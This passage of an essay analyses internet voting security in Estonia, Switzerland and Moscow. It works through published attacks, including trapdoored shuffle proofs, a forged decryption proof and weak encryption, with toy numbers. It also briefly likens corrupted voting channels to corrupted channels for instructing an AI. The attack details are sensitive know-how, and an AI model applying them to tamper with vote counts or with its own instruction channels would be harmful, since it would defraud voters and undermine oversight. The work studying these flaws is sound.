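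Springall, Halderman and colleagues described such an attack in *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014). They observed the 2013 local elections, studied the published source code and official videos, and built a laboratory copy of the system to attack. In one attack, malware recorded the voter's PIN, waited until she could no longer check her vote, and then used her identity card to cast a replacement. If she had checked the first vote, her phone would have shown the right candidate. In another, they infected the server that counted the votes. They also criticised officials' everyday security, including passwords visible in the videos, and advised Estonia to stop using the system.

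The electoral authorities rejected the advice and replied that internet voting had withstood years of reviews and tests. The 2017 system nevertheless removes much of the danger from an infected counting server, because an auditor can now verify the shuffle and decryption without trusting the machine that performed them. It does not stop malware from voting again in the voter's name.

Olivier Pereira's *Individual Verifiability and Revoting in the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2022) describes an attack that needs only a corrupted voting application on the voter's computer. The application casts the vote she wants, then casts a later one for another candidate, and gives her the QR code for the first. Her phone correctly reports that the server holds her vote, but that vote won't count because the later one replaces it. In *On the Auditability of the Estonian IVXV System* (2023), Sutopo,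 Haines and Rønne examined how well auditors could verify the system and presented another attack on the individual check.

In *Breaking and Fixing Vote Privacy of the Estonian E-Voting Protocol IVXV* (2022), Johannes Müller found that the protocol also failed to keep votes private, even in situations its designers meant to cover, and he proposed a repair. Like Pereira's, his result shows what an attacker could do, but it isn't evidence that anybody has done it in an election.

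Notifying voters whenever the server accepts a new vote in their name is an obvious remedy for the attacks on the phone check, but the notice could also alert a coercer. Repeat voting protects a coerced voter only if the coercer can't find out about it. Treier points out that the national identity system may already reveal repeat votes, because its services log when people sign something remotely, and people can view their own logs. After the election, a coercer could demand to see the voter's log. It wouldn't show whom she had voted for, but it could show that she had voted again.

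Treier suggests filtering the logs in the near term and perhaps later giving people a separate credential for voting. He warns that any remedy must keep the logs useful for detecting misuse. This will be difficult, because a coercer can learn of a second vote from the same entry that an honest voter would need to discover a vote she never cast.

### Testing the auditor's software

Before 2024, the auditor had no general way to confirm that the votes coming out of processing were the ones that had gone in. A simple comparison doesn't work, because officials are supposed to remove some votes along the way. Treier and his student Kristjan Düüna found that an insider could therefore substitute votes during processing, and that later checks might not detect the change.

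Their solution is a form of bookkeeping. Suppose 1,000 signed votes go in. Four turn out to be technically invalid, 50 give way to a later online vote, 6 give way to a paper ballot, and 940 go forward to the count. The auditor takes a hash of each encrypted vote and checks that

$$B_1 \setminus E = B_2 \cup L_1 \cup L_2.$$

Here $B_1$ is the set of 1,000 votes that went in and $E$ is the set of 4 invalid ones. The remaining 996 must all appear among the 940 votes to be counted ($B_2$), the 50 replaced online ($L_1$) or the 6 replaced on paper ($L_2$), and those lists must contain nothing else. If an insider swaps a vote for a new one, the new vote's hash has no match in $B_1$.

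Arne Koitmäe, the head of the State Electoral Office, told ERR that auditors had previously checked this stage by hand. His office quickly fixed this weakness by adding the researchers' check to the auditing software for the 2024 European election. But the check would not detect an insider moving a valid vote from the 940 to the list of votes replaced on paper, because the two sides of the equation would still match. It can also miss duplicates unless the auditor looks for them separately.

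Treier then tested the published auditing tool on artificial election files with 17 deliberate faults. Six were mismatches of the kind the tool was designed to find, and it detected five of them. It missed the sixth, in which Treier had added a vote and altered the logs to match. The other 11 faults, such as counting an earlier vote instead of the last one, were outside the tool's scope, and it detected none of them.

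In Kesknädal's *Riigikohus tühistas otsuse mobiilhääletuse korraldamiseks. Lisatud Mihhail Kõlvarti kommentaar* (2026), Mihhail Kõlvart, the leader of the opposition Centre Party, cites the figure of 5 out of 17 as evidence that auditors can't detect attacks. That goes too far, because Treier tested one tool and says his figures don't describe the official audit as a whole. But Treier's results show why a report of "no anomalies" is weak evidence by itself. An Estonian audit has no equivalent of a risk limit.

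In the local elections of October 2025, a voter with a home-made voting application submitted the same encrypted vote more than once. The auditor's software reported an anomaly because nobody had prepared it for a vote that appeared among both the counted and the cancelled votes. The State Electoral Office is developing software for 2027 that lets the auditor independently repeat the checks on vote processing, and it plans to test this software with deliberate faults.

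### Disputed results and complaints

In 2023 the nationalist party EKRE was ahead until officials announced the online votes, and then lost to the Reform Party. Almost 70% of Reform's supporters had voted online, while EKRE's had mostly used paper, according to ERR's *Justice chancellor*. That difference would produce a late swing without any fraud. EKRE's leader, Martin Helme, still demanded to see where the votes had come from and how officials had counted them. The second count on Monday gave the same result as the first, but decrypting the same votes twice can't reveal whether someone altered them beforehand. ODIHR found the claims of fraud unsubstantiated.

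A smaller share of voters, 41.7%, voted online in the 2024 European election. That year parliament moved many of the detailed rules on internet voting into law, as the Supreme Court had required in 2019 and 2023. The governing majority passed the changes without opposition support. Members of parliament told ODIHR that neither they nor the public had ever discussed in detail how principles such as ballot secrecy should apply online, mainly because so few people understand the technology.

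ODIHR recommends broad agreement before any further major change. It also recommends clear conditions for stopping an online vote or declaring it invalid, a right for observers to complain in the public interest, and checks for signs that several people have voted one after another on the same device. These checks are a response to allegations of abuse in places such as care homes.

Estonia's Supreme Court (Riigikohus) received a record 53 complaints about the 2025 local elections and upheld nine at least in part, according to its own summary, *Riigikohtule esitati seoses tänavuste kohaliku omavalitsuse volikogu valimistega 53 kaebust* (2025). In one ruling, the court held that observers need access to the requirements for online voting before the trial vote. It also held that officials can publish source code by then even if they later change it, as long as the changes are public and easy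 to trace.

### The ruling on phone voting

Until now, Estonians have used phones to identify themselves and to check votes, but not to vote. A 2024 law let the National Electoral Committee allow phone voting, but in June 2025 the committee declined. Its chair, Ingrid Kullerkann, explained to the Supreme Court that nobody could audit phone voting as thoroughly as voting by computer, though the committee had not found it insecure. Kullerkann wrote that the committee could not accept this risk to the election's credibility even if there were no errors. On 29 October 2026, a majority of the committee decided that the risks were now low enough to allow voting apps for Android and iOS in the parliamentary election of March 2027.

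Election observer Märt Põder and the organisation Ausad Valimised ("Fair Elections") challenged the decision to permit phone voting. On 27 November the Supreme Court partly upheld their complaint in case 5-26-45 and overturned the decision. *Riigikohus tühistas otsuse mobiilhääletuse korraldamiseks* (Tähismaa, 2026) sets out the court's reasons.

The voting apps would have reached voters through Apple's App Store and Google Play. The court held that a state which hands much of a public task to a private company must supervise that company as closely as the task's importance demands. Estonia could not supervise Apple and Google this way, because their stores would have distributed the apps on their own standard terms, outside Estonian law. The court thought it unrealistic to expect Estonia to enforce its election rules against companies of that size.

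The app stores have to alter an uploaded app so that it runs on different kinds of phone. Only the election auditor could independently check whether the resulting apps matched the source code, and the number of versions and the stores' restrictions on access made a complete check impossible. The court could not rule out that a store might change the app for commercial or malicious reasons. It also noted that the stores would be responsible for keeping out fake voting apps, a growing threat because of AI.

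The court did not find that anyone had tampered with an app, and said it didn't need to. In its view, an election appears honest only if tampering is practically impossible, and the measures against tampering must be subject to Estonian law. The committee had also failed to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, since phone voting would have increased turnout only slightly.

The ruling leaves voting by computer in place for March 2027. The court stood by its earlier decisions on internet voting in general and noted that the law requires voting applications for the most common computer operating systems where this is technically possible. It also accepted that the stores may distribute the app for *checking* votes, because that app has a secondary role. This distinction is sensible because a corrupted checking app could reveal a vote or lie about it, but could not change a vote cast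 on a computer. If the same store supplied both apps, it could alter the vote and hide the change. Officials had already told ODIHR that phone voting gave people with only one mobile device no separate way to check their votes.

Kõlvart welcomed the ruling and argued that voting by computer carries similar risks. He is right about malware, which can also infect laptops. But the court's main objection doesn't apply to computers, because voters download the application from the state's election site.

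The same objection would apply if people instructed an AI from their phones. Google runs one of the two stores and also builds some of the most advanced AI models, so it could alter the software people used to instruct its own AI. Most governments would be no better able than Estonia's to prevent this.

### Confidence without checking

Public trust in internet voting has been high in Estonia, and some studies put it at 70–80% before 2023. In a poll that EKRE commissioned after its defeat that year, 38% of respondents considered internet voting unreliable. Few Estonians would have grounds for trust if it came mainly from checking their own votes.

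In *Creating trust and distrust in internet voting*, Dueñas-Cid and Romanov (2026) looked for other explanations. They interviewed experts and used Q-methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers group people who rank them similarly. They identified three outlooks. One combines trust in institutions with habit and convenience, another is a call for more openness and accessibility, and the third is a concern about insecurity, concentrated control and human error. The arguments for trust were well developed and drew on people's experience, while the arguments for distrust were less distinct and mixed technical worries with political ones.

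This method shows how people reason but doesn't measure how many hold each view. Other evidence, though, suggests that habit and institutions matter more than verification. Priit Vinkel of the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian think tank, observes that people who vote online once tend to keep doing so. Trust also divides along party lines, although supporters of every party can use the same phone check. The parties that fully support internet voting told ODIHR that they trusted the electoral authorities and the auditor, and pointed out that nobody questions online banking. Verification plays some part in this trust, since these parties rely on an auditor to check the count, but most voters trust someone else to do the checking.

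Dueñas-Cid and Romanov conclude that scepticism lacks a developed structure. That may be true of the citizens they studied, but it doesn't show that the doubts are unfounded. Pereira's attack and Treier's tests are as precise as any argument for the system, and Põder persuaded the Supreme Court. People may be right about the system even if they can't explain their distrust or trust it only out of habit.

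A new channel for instructing an AI would start without the two decades of routine use that Estonia's voting system has had. Its operators could build the same kind of confidence by running it smoothly for years, but that confidence would persist even if somebody corrupted the channel without disrupting it.

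## Switzerland: published proofs, their flaws and a lost password

In February 2019 Swiss Post announced a public test of sVote, its new internet voting system developed by the Spanish company Scytl. It released the source code so that outsiders could look for faults before the system was used in a real vote. Four cantons had used an older version since 2016, under a certificate that covered up to half of their voters. Swiss Post wanted approval to offer the new version to all voters, because its servers would also produce proofs that they had shuffled and decrypted the votes correctly.

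*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed on 12 March, about two weeks into the test, that a server could change votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed verification. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern had found the same flaw independently.

### A commitment with two openings

To prove that it shuffled the ballots correctly, a server commits to the order in which it rearranged them and then answers challenges about that order. sVote's commitments tied the server to one order only if nobody knew how certain public numbers, called the commitment parameters, were related.

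The referendum's small numbers are enough to show the problem. All multiplication is again modulo 23. Let the parameters be 4 and 12. To commit to a value $a$, the server picks a random number $r$ and publishes $4^r \cdot 12^a$. For the value 1 and the random number 2, this gives

$$4^2 \cdot 12^1 = 192 \equiv 8.$$

With numbers hundreds of digits long, a server that knows only the parameters couldn't open this commitment as any other value. But 12 is $4^5$, and a server that knows this hidden 5 can claim that it committed to 4. It needs the new random number $2 + 5 \cdot (1 - 4) = -13$, which is 9 modulo 11, and then

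$$4^9 \cdot 12^4 \equiv 13 \cdot 13 = 169 \equiv 8.$$

Cryptographers call such a hidden relation a *trapdoor*. In sVote, each mixing server generated its own parameters by raising a fixed number to random powers, so it had the trapdoor in memory. A dishonest server could keep the powers instead of erasing them, and the proof did not show how the server had generated the parameters.

Two parts of the shuffle proof rely on the same commitment. In the first, the server shows that it committed to a genuine reordering, with no ballot dropped or repeated. In the second, it shows that its output ballots match that reordering. With the trapdoor, the server can use the honest numbers in the first part and then use different numbers that fit the altered ballots in the second.

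Lewis, Pereira and Teague published a worked example of a forged shuffle proof that passed verification. sVote represents candidates by prime numbers. The four votes that went into the shuffle were for 2, 2, 3 and 7, and the votes that came out were for 2, 3, 3 and 7, so candidate 3 overtook candidate 2.

The verifier would therefore have reported "valid" for a changed result. A new verifier written from the same specification would also have missed the change, because parameters with a known trapdoor look exactly like parameters without one. Lewis and colleagues concluded that no change to the audit alone could expose the manipulation. The servers had to generate their parameters differently, for instance by deriving them from a public hash so that nobody could arrange a relation between them, and every verifier had to check that they had done so.

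An attacker would have needed control of a mixing server. For the published forgery, which suits the first server in the series, the attacker also needed the random numbers used to encrypt the altered votes, which an infected voting device could leak. An attacker who controlled the last server didn't need those numbers. They could decrypt the votes and, if a candidate was losing, add a vote for that candidate to every ballot. This worked only if voters were allowed several choices and the prime number representing the candidate was suitable for the attack. Otherwise, the attacker could still spoil ballots whose votes they opposed.

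The Federal Chancellery, which supervises the trials, pointed out that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system. This offered little reassurance, because the proofs are meant for cases where an attacker is already inside.

### A false proof of decryption

Two weeks later, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reported a fault in the decryption proof as well. sVote used the weak version of the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the hash leaves out part of the statement the official is proving.

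In the referendum, an official who decrypts a ballot must prove that he divided by the right number, which is the ballot's first half raised to the power of the secret key, 3. Suppose he starts the proof before he has a ballot. He decides to divide by 16, and publishes 4 (which is $4^1$) and 12 as the opening pair of the proof. The hash covers these numbers but not the ballot's first half, so he can already compute the challenge. If it is 2, his answer is $1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$. That satisfies the verifier's first equation, because he really does know the key. He then looks for a first half that satisfies the second equation, and finds 2:

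$$2^7 = 128 \equiv 13, \qquad 12 \cdot 16^2 \equiv 13 \pmod{23}.$$

The proof passes, but the correct number for a ballot whose first half is 2 is $2^3 = 8$, not 16, so the official has "proved" a false decryption.

A cheat running a server still needed an encrypted ballot with that first half. Each sVote server shuffled the ballots before partly decrypting them, so he could disguise a real ballot during the shuffle to produce the required first half. To complete the shuffle proof, he again needed the voter's random number. He also couldn't choose the result of the false decryption, which would almost certainly be a meaningless number. He could therefore cancel votes for a party he opposed but could not transfer them to his own.

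Somebody would probably have noticed the meaningless votes, because ordinary ballots should never produce any. The formal audit would still have passed, because its rule for invalid votes was to list them and confirm that they were invalid. Lewis and colleagues doubted that investigators who didn't know about the flaw could trace the cause, at least without endangering the secrecy of some votes.

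### What the security proof took for granted

Scytl had a formal proof that sVote was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffle proofs were sound and did not model how the servers generated their parameters. For the decryption proof, the document containing the security argument described a correct method, but the specification described a different one, and the programmers followed the specification.

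*How not to prove your election outcome*, a longer paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues with the same title as the second report, shows that the voters' own check had failed too. An infected device could send a meaningless vote and still obtain the return codes printed beside the voter's real choice. The voter would believe her vote was safe, but officials would later discard it as invalid. In another attack, an infected device and one compromised server component could substitute a return code and pass the audit if someone had rigged the election's parameters beforehand.

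Haines and colleagues found one of the weaknesses in the older version of sVote, which several cantons had already used in binding votes, and another in a system used for a state election in New South Wales. These weaknesses could have allowed fraud, but they are not evidence that any occurred. Unverifiable parameters were also fairly common in the other vote-shuffling software they examined.

Nothing suggested that Scytl had planted the trapdoor on purpose. Well-intentioned programmers who didn't fully understand the cryptography could easily have written the same code. But a saboteur would also pick a flaw that looks like an accident, so it's impossible to tell from the code alone whether the trapdoor was deliberate.

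A channel for instructing an AI would have the same weakness if the AI accepted every instruction that came with a valid proof.

### The Swiss standard

Outsiders found these faults partly because a federal ordinance on electronic voting required operators of systems above a certain scale to publish their source code free of charge. It also allowed anyone to study, run and write about the code. Swiss Post nevertheless asked researchers to sign an agreement that could delay publication by 45 days. Lewis and her colleagues didn't enrol. They worked from a copy that was circulating online, which people with official access confirmed was authentic. The work took a small team a few weeks part-time, which suggests that nobody had examined the code thoroughly before.

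The ordinance also set the standard that sVote failed, called *complete verifiability*. Voters must be able to confirm that the system recorded their choice, and auditors must be able to confirm the count, even if an attacker controls every server component except one. Haines and colleagues list what this guarantee assumed about each part of the 2019 system:

| Part of the system | Assumption |
|---|---|
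| Printing office | Honest, because it sees every return code |
| Voter's device | Keeps the vote secret, but may try to change it |
| Central voting server | None |
| Components that compute return codes | At least one is honest |
| Components that shuffle and decrypt | At least one is honest |
| Auditors | At least one is honest |

End-to-end verifiability is stricter than complete verifiability, because the evidence for the count must hold even if every server is dishonest. Complete verifiability also doesn't require a public bulletin board. A Swiss citizen can read the code but may have to trust the auditors that the count is correct.

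The cantons used no version of sVote in the referendum of May 2019 or in the federal elections that October. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* record what followed. In June 2019 the government shelved its plan to make internet voting a regular way to vote, then redesigned the trials with help from Swiss and foreign specialists in computing, cryptography and political science. In April 2022 the first independent examination found that Swiss Post had improved its system significantly but still had work to do, some of it substantial. New rules took effect that July. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau resumed trials with the vote of 18 June 2023, and Graubünden received permission to join them from March 2024. Each licence covers a limited share of the electorate.

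The redesigned system still sends voters return codes and divides the work among several control components, at least one of which must be honest. The components that check votes and return the codes are part of Swiss Post's infrastructure. These four servers are less independent than four run by rival parties would be, because one instruction from management, or one corrupt administrator with wide enough access, might affect all four. The proofs can't show how well Swiss Post separates them.

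Researchers kept finding faults in the new system. In 2022 one of them reported flaws, the most serious of which let an attacker use a malicious USB stick to run their own program on a voting computer. That researcher, who leads the ranking in Swiss Post's reward programme for reported flaws, confirms in Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* that the attack no longer works.

### Three weeks of invited attacks

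Swiss Post now runs a public intrusion test every year. In the sixth, from 6 to 24 July 2026, people connected to the test system from 5,479 internet addresses in 107 countries, about twice as many addresses as the year before. According to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026), they sent in 85 reports, of which Swiss Post confirmed six. It rated none critical, one high, one medium and four low. The one rated high could have disrupted the voting server but, by Swiss Post's account, could not have affected the security of the votes cast. Swiss Post paid 38,000 francs in rewards. In 2025 it confirmed one finding, which had no bearing on security, and paid 500 francs.

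These results are mildly encouraging. Many people tried to get in, some of them for money, and Swiss Post can now repair the faults they found. The headline of Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) ("hackers find no hole") overstates the result, given the six confirmed faults.

But the participants attacked a copy of the system, which had no real voters with infected laptops and no canton staff looking after real keys. The test also would not have revealed a printing office that leaked return codes. The number of addresses is also a poor measure of effort, since one person can use many addresses and many visitors may have looked around for only ten minutes. The test has no equivalent of a risk limit, because nobody can calculate the chance that three weeks of volunteer attacks will uncover a given flaw. The top reward was up to 230,000 euros, and someone who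 wanted to decide a national vote might pay more for a flaw.

The 2019 test is the best argument for caution. During the test, people found the flaws that ended sVote by reading the code and working through the mathematics, without trying to break into the system. If everyone had spent those weeks attacking the server and failed, Swiss Post could have announced that no one had breached the ballot box, but its servers would still have been able to produce a proof of a false result that passed verification.

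### The votes that nobody could read in Basel

On 5 March 2026, three days before a federal referendum, Basel-Stadt told the Federal Chancellery that it might be unable to decrypt its online votes. Staff had discovered the problem while preparing for the count. About 10,300 Swiss citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online in the canton, and roughly a fifth of them did. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports 2,048 votes. A cantonal spokesman told Swissinfo that officials had tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and that none had worked.

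By Saturday evening the canton had given up hope of opening the ballot box in time. It delayed publishing its official result until 21 March, the last permitted date, in case somebody found a solution. The missing votes could not have changed any of the federal results, and Basel-Stadt had no cantonal questions on the ballot. The Chancellery nevertheless agreed that the canton had violated the voters' political rights. Christine D'Souza, a former member of the cantonal parliament who lives just across the border in Alsace, stood outside Basel's city hall with a sign that read "My vote doesn't count." She complained that the canton had warned people too late for them to vote another way.

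The failure resembles the cryptologists' loss of a key in 2025, but they could rerun their election within days. Return codes couldn't have prevented it, because the system had recorded the votes. The votes were intact, and by all official accounts nobody had changed them.

The Chancellery said that the storage medium contained a key needed for decryption. Reversemode compared the official statements with the published code and concluded that the sticks probably held the passwords of the electoral board, the citizens or officials who jointly guard the count. These passwords are 24 to 64 characters long, too long to guess. The system derives its last decryption key from them and then erases them, so searching the computer afterwards would have been useless.

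If this is right, the lost password would have voided the online vote even if everything else had worked, because the key depends on all the members' passwords. A threshold scheme wouldn't have helped if all the sticks failed. The canton would then have needed another kind of backup, such as sealed paper copies in separate safes, though each copy could be stolen. A simpler precaution is to test the sticks before voting opens and again while there is still time to send people paper ballots.

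It is harder to explain why three sticks would fail together. Reversemode doesn't believe this can happen by chance. He suspects that someone with access to the sticks entered wrong PINs until they erased themselves, as many secure models do, and he points out that opponents of internet voting had something to gain. This is conjecture. Three sticks of the same model, prepared in the same way and kept in the same place, could share a defect or a mistake, which would make a triple failure more likely than three separate accidents. It is also uncertain how many sticks failed. According to a question submitted to the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, the cantonal parliament, official statements differed on whether it was one or several. Its submitter also asked whether there was no backup.

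The public prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry after the police's digital crime unit found indications that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. An initial suspicion is enough to start an investigation but does not establish fraud. The canton commissioned its own external investigation and suspended its e-voting trial until 31 December 2026. The cause was apparently still unpublished in early December, so nobody outside the inquiries could say whether a defect, an error or sabotage left Basel's votes uncounted.

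The canton and the Chancellery both stressed that the fault lay outside Swiss Post's system. Michael Hermann, a political scientist, told Swissinfo that human error is also related to the system, which ought to make such errors impossible. He is right that the distinction means little to a voter, though no system can fully prevent human error. If a design relies on cantonal staff to keep passwords readable for weeks, their storage methods should be treated as part of it. The proofs, the code review and the intrusion tests had all concentrated on the other parts.

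Before the suspension, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt had decided to extend internet voting to as many as 30% of voters, probably from the second half of 2026 (*Regierungsratsbeschluss vom 12. August 2025*). Now even the original users cannot vote online. According to a parliamentary motion, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (2026), people with visual impairments can no longer vote without help, and voting papers may again reach citizens abroad too late. Whether the trial resumes depends partly on the external investigation.

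### Expansion elsewhere

The other cantons, St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau, continued with e-voting after reviewing their procedures and adding safeguards. The Swiss Federal Chancellery approved them on 17 April for the vote of 14 June, judging a repeat of the Basel failure very unlikely. Outsiders have to take that judgement largely on trust because the cause is unknown, although regular tests of the sticks would reduce the danger whatever the cause.

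Lucerne received permission to test internet voting starting with the vote of 27 September 2026, and Neuchâtel planned to return to it in November. Geneva, which in 2003 became the first canton to offer internet voting, gave up its own system in 2019, partly to save money. On 29 October 2026 its parliament voted 78 to 8 to resume internet voting with Swiss Post's system. Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026) reports that the canton hopes to start with the vote of 6 June 2027 and will apply for a federal licence in January. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that Graubünden, Lucerne, Neuchâtel, St Gallen and Thurgau want to expand their trials.

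As more cantons adopt the same system, a flaw in its specification would affect more votes. Geneva's parliamentary committee welcomed the chance to stop bearing the costs and risks of its own system alone. But Switzerland no longer has a second system, which would probably have different faults.

Swiss Post also plans to hand part of the operation to Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, from the start of 2028. Swisscom will process public data, such as the date of a vote, the questions and the names of candidates. Swiss Post says in Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) that the components that provide verifiability and protect ballot secrecy will stay in its own data centre. The change therefore does not spread the control components among independent operators, which would have made it safer to assume that one of them is honest.

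Public data must be correct even though it need not be secret. If an intruder at Swisscom swapped the labels for yes and no on the screen, a voter who pressed yes would send a no. The return code should then match the code for no on her printed sheet, and she would discover the swap if she compared the codes.

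## Moscow: online voting and the dispute over its results

Moscow's government built the city's online voting system, runs its servers and decides which of its records outsiders can see. In September 2021 Muscovites used it to vote for the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. Opposition-backed candidates led the paper count in eight of the city's fifteen districts. The next day the city released the online results, and candidates backed by the authorities won all fifteen.

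### The city's platform and the federal one

The system belongs to the Department of Information Technology, which answers to the mayor. In 2017 city hall announced a *blockchain* for votes on its consultation website, Active Citizen. A blockchain is a list of records grouped into blocks, each containing a hash of the block before it, so anyone who changes an old record must also change every later block. City hall said this made the votes impossible to change and let every internet user verify them. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Democratic Illusion through the Technological Illusion*, asks whether the blockchain did more to strengthen city hall's power than to share it with residents.

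The department first used the blockchain in binding elections in 2019. One part of the platform identifies voters and issues electronic ballots, while another collects the encrypted votes and counts them. This separation is meant to prevent anyone from linking a name to a vote, but the department's computers hold both sets of data, as Aleksei Rybin points out in a discussion among nine Russian specialists (Buzin, Isavnin and colleagues, *Experience and Prospects of Remote Electronic Voting*). In 2021 observers could read the blockchain only through restricted computers at monitoring points or on a website that the department controlled.

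Six other regions voted online in 2021 on a separate federal platform developed by the telecoms company Rostelecom and the software firm Waves Enterprise. Vakarjuk, Snetkov and Willemson's *Russian Federal Remote E-voting Scheme of 2021* reconstructs how the platform worked, because the organisers had never published a full specification. The platform added up encrypted votes and published a proof of correct decryption, so observers could check that the votes were tallied as recorded. Decryption required two keys. One stayed in a secure hardware module, and the organiser split the other among people it had chosen.

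Voters on the federal platform could find their encrypted vote on a public website but couldn't check which choice it contained. Rostelecom and the body that registered voters ran all the blockchain's computers, and the website became inaccessible a month after the election. Moscow's platform, unlike the federal one, let people vote again and gave the public no way to check the total, and both differences mattered in 2021.

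### Encryption that fell in minutes

In July 2019 the city posted some of its source code and offered rewards of up to two million roubles, about $30,000, for successful attacks. One challenge was to decrypt sample messages within 12 hours, the length of election day. The French cryptographer Pierrick Gaudry did so in much less time. *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Gaudry and Golovnev, 2019) describes the attack.

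The system encrypted each vote with three layers of ElGamal, using prime numbers of fewer than 256 bits. On an ordinary four-core desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, free software recovered the three private keys in 425, 507 and 314 seconds. The total was about 21 minutes, which three computers working at once could cut to under nine. Another free program had not finished after four days.

Three layers of encryption don't make up for the short keys, because an attacker can work on the three public keys separately, which only triples the work. Gaudry and Golovnev suspect that the developers hoped the layers would be enough. The developers may have used short keys because the blockchain's programming language can't directly handle numbers longer than 256 bits.

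The developers switched to a single layer with a 1,024-bit prime. Alexander Golovnev, then at Harvard, soon found that it still leaked information (Golovnev (2019), *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System*). The fault was similar to the one that ruled out 5 as a base for the toy referendum. Using the referendum's numbers, suppose the two candidates are numbered 3 and 5. With the random number 2, the second half of the ballot is 6 for the first candidate and 10 for the second. Modulo 23, 6 is a square and 10 isn't, and the same difference appears whatever random number is used. In a race between two strong candidates, an outsider could therefore have followed the count throughout election day, although Russian law forbids publishing early results.

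The developers at first denied that this was a threat. On 28 August they held a final public trial with two options, one whose number was a square and one whose number was not. The published code still had the flaw, but the program that volunteers received already contained a fix. The fix was welcome, but it meant that anyone who reviewed the published code was reviewing a different program from the one people were using. The developers added the fix to the public code on 6 September, two days before the election. The final version squared each candidate's number before encrypting it, which removed the difference between squares and non-squares.

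Kirill Polyakov, who led the department's blockchain team, later wrote that most key participants considered the experiment a success and the system resistant to hacking (Polyakov (2021), *How Moscow organized voting on blockchain in 2020*). That is partly fair for the version used on election day. Gaudry and Golovnev thought nobody could realistically break a 1,024-bit key within 12 hours, though they considered it too short to keep votes secret for years. Their main complaints were the lack of a specification and the last-minute changes.

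### The first disputed seat

About 10,000 people in three districts voted online on 8 September 2019. In District 30, the independent candidate Roman Yuneman won among paper ballots but lost online by 665 votes, and so lost the seat by 84 votes.

After voting ended, the organisers put the private key on the blockchain so that people could check the decryption. A few hours later they cut off public access. Journalists had already copied the data, and they used the key to decrypt 9,810 ballots (Meduza, *Technical difficulties*). The recovered votes raised questions about the election but couldn't settle them. Gaudry and Golovnev believe the city cut access because of bad press about privacy. Once the key was public, anyone who could connect a voter with her encrypted ballot could read her vote. A zero-knowledge proof of decryption would have let people check the count without this risk to privacy.

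The electronic precincts also printed receipts from the blockchain, with the votes still encrypted, and kept them in ballot boxes. These receipts could not substitute for paper ballots because no voter had inspected them. A recount could show only that the receipts matched the blockchain.

### September 2021

Two years later, about 1,893,000 Muscovites voted online and 1,946,000 at polling stations, according to Buzin and colleagues. United Russia, the ruling party, won 29.4% of the vote at polling stations and 44.8% online.

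In District 198, with 99.57% of the vote counted, independent Anastasia Bryukhanova led Galina Khovanskaya by 27.14% to 25.55% (Meduza, *Flipping Moscow*, 2021). Khovanskaya, whom the mayor supported, then won the online vote by 13 points and took the seat. Online votes also changed the winner in seven other districts, each time defeating a candidate recommended by "Smart Voting", opposition leader Alexei Navalny's campaign to unite votes against the authorities.

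The other regions published their online results on the evening of 19 September, but Moscow published its own the next day. Artem Kostyrko, a city official, attributed the delay to the large number of transactions to decrypt (Marokhovskaya and Romanovskiy (2021), *Electronic Ballots of Pamfilova Sharpened "Churov's Saw"*). Eduard Lysenko, the head of the department, blamed repeat voting, which had led staff to recount everything several times.

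Observers couldn't watch any of this. Their computer's connection to the blockchain failed at 20:00 on the last day, and an opposition councillor said it was still down at 09:00, when printed results appeared (Russian Election Monitor, *Remote electronic voting*, 2021). Officials first called the outage a technical failure. According to a later account, the FSB, Russia's security service, had revoked the access key.

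Like Estonia, Moscow offered repeat voting as a defence against coercion. Alexei Venediktov, the radio editor who headed the city's public observation committee, said 300,000 people had used this option. To support it, the system had to link each person's votes without revealing who that person was. The city never showed outsiders how the system did this.

### A public record that could not produce the result

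A programmer, Pyotr Zhizhin, downloaded the whole database from the observers' website and tried to recount the election. Meduza's *Stop the steal, rock the vote* (2021) sets out what he found:

- The records of incoming votes didn't show the voter's district or which votes were repeats. Even with the saved hashes of two votes by one person, he couldn't connect them.
- More than a third of the encrypted ballots had never been decrypted in the database.
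- The system had issued 1,943,590 ballots and received 2,021,969, which is 78,379 more.

Repeat voting could explain the surplus, since one person could submit several ballots, but no outsider could check whether it did. Meduza reports more than 650,000 repeat-vote transactions, about eight times the surplus. The two figures may count different things, but the published data was not enough to reconcile them.

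Zhizhin's analysis proves that the public record could not have produced the official result. Officials must have used other data, or another program, that observers couldn't see. This is a serious failure whether or not anyone cheated. The analysis doesn't prove fraud, because an honest count that used a hidden list of repeat votes would have left the same gaps.

### Reading the vote shares

Analysts therefore looked for signs of fraud in the results themselves. Officials had an innocent explanation for the gap between paper and online votes. Public employees had turned out online in large numbers, while opposition parties had told their supporters to vote on paper. The economist Tatiana Mikhailova and others pointed out that honest mobilisation and fraud should affect the other parties differently. Some invented percentages show why:

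| What happens | United Russia | Communists | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on paper | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Online, 20 extra loyal voters join every 100 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Online, someone moves 12 Communist votes to United Russia | 42 | 18 | 40 |
| Online, 12 loyal voters join and 12 Communists stay away | 42 | 18 | 40 |

If extra loyal voters had produced United Russia's online gains, every other party's share would have fallen. Across Moscow, the results looked as though votes had been moved from the Communists to United Russia, which would leave the other parties' shares unchanged. United Russia also gained most online in districts that usually favour the opposition, where someone rigging the vote would have needed the most votes.

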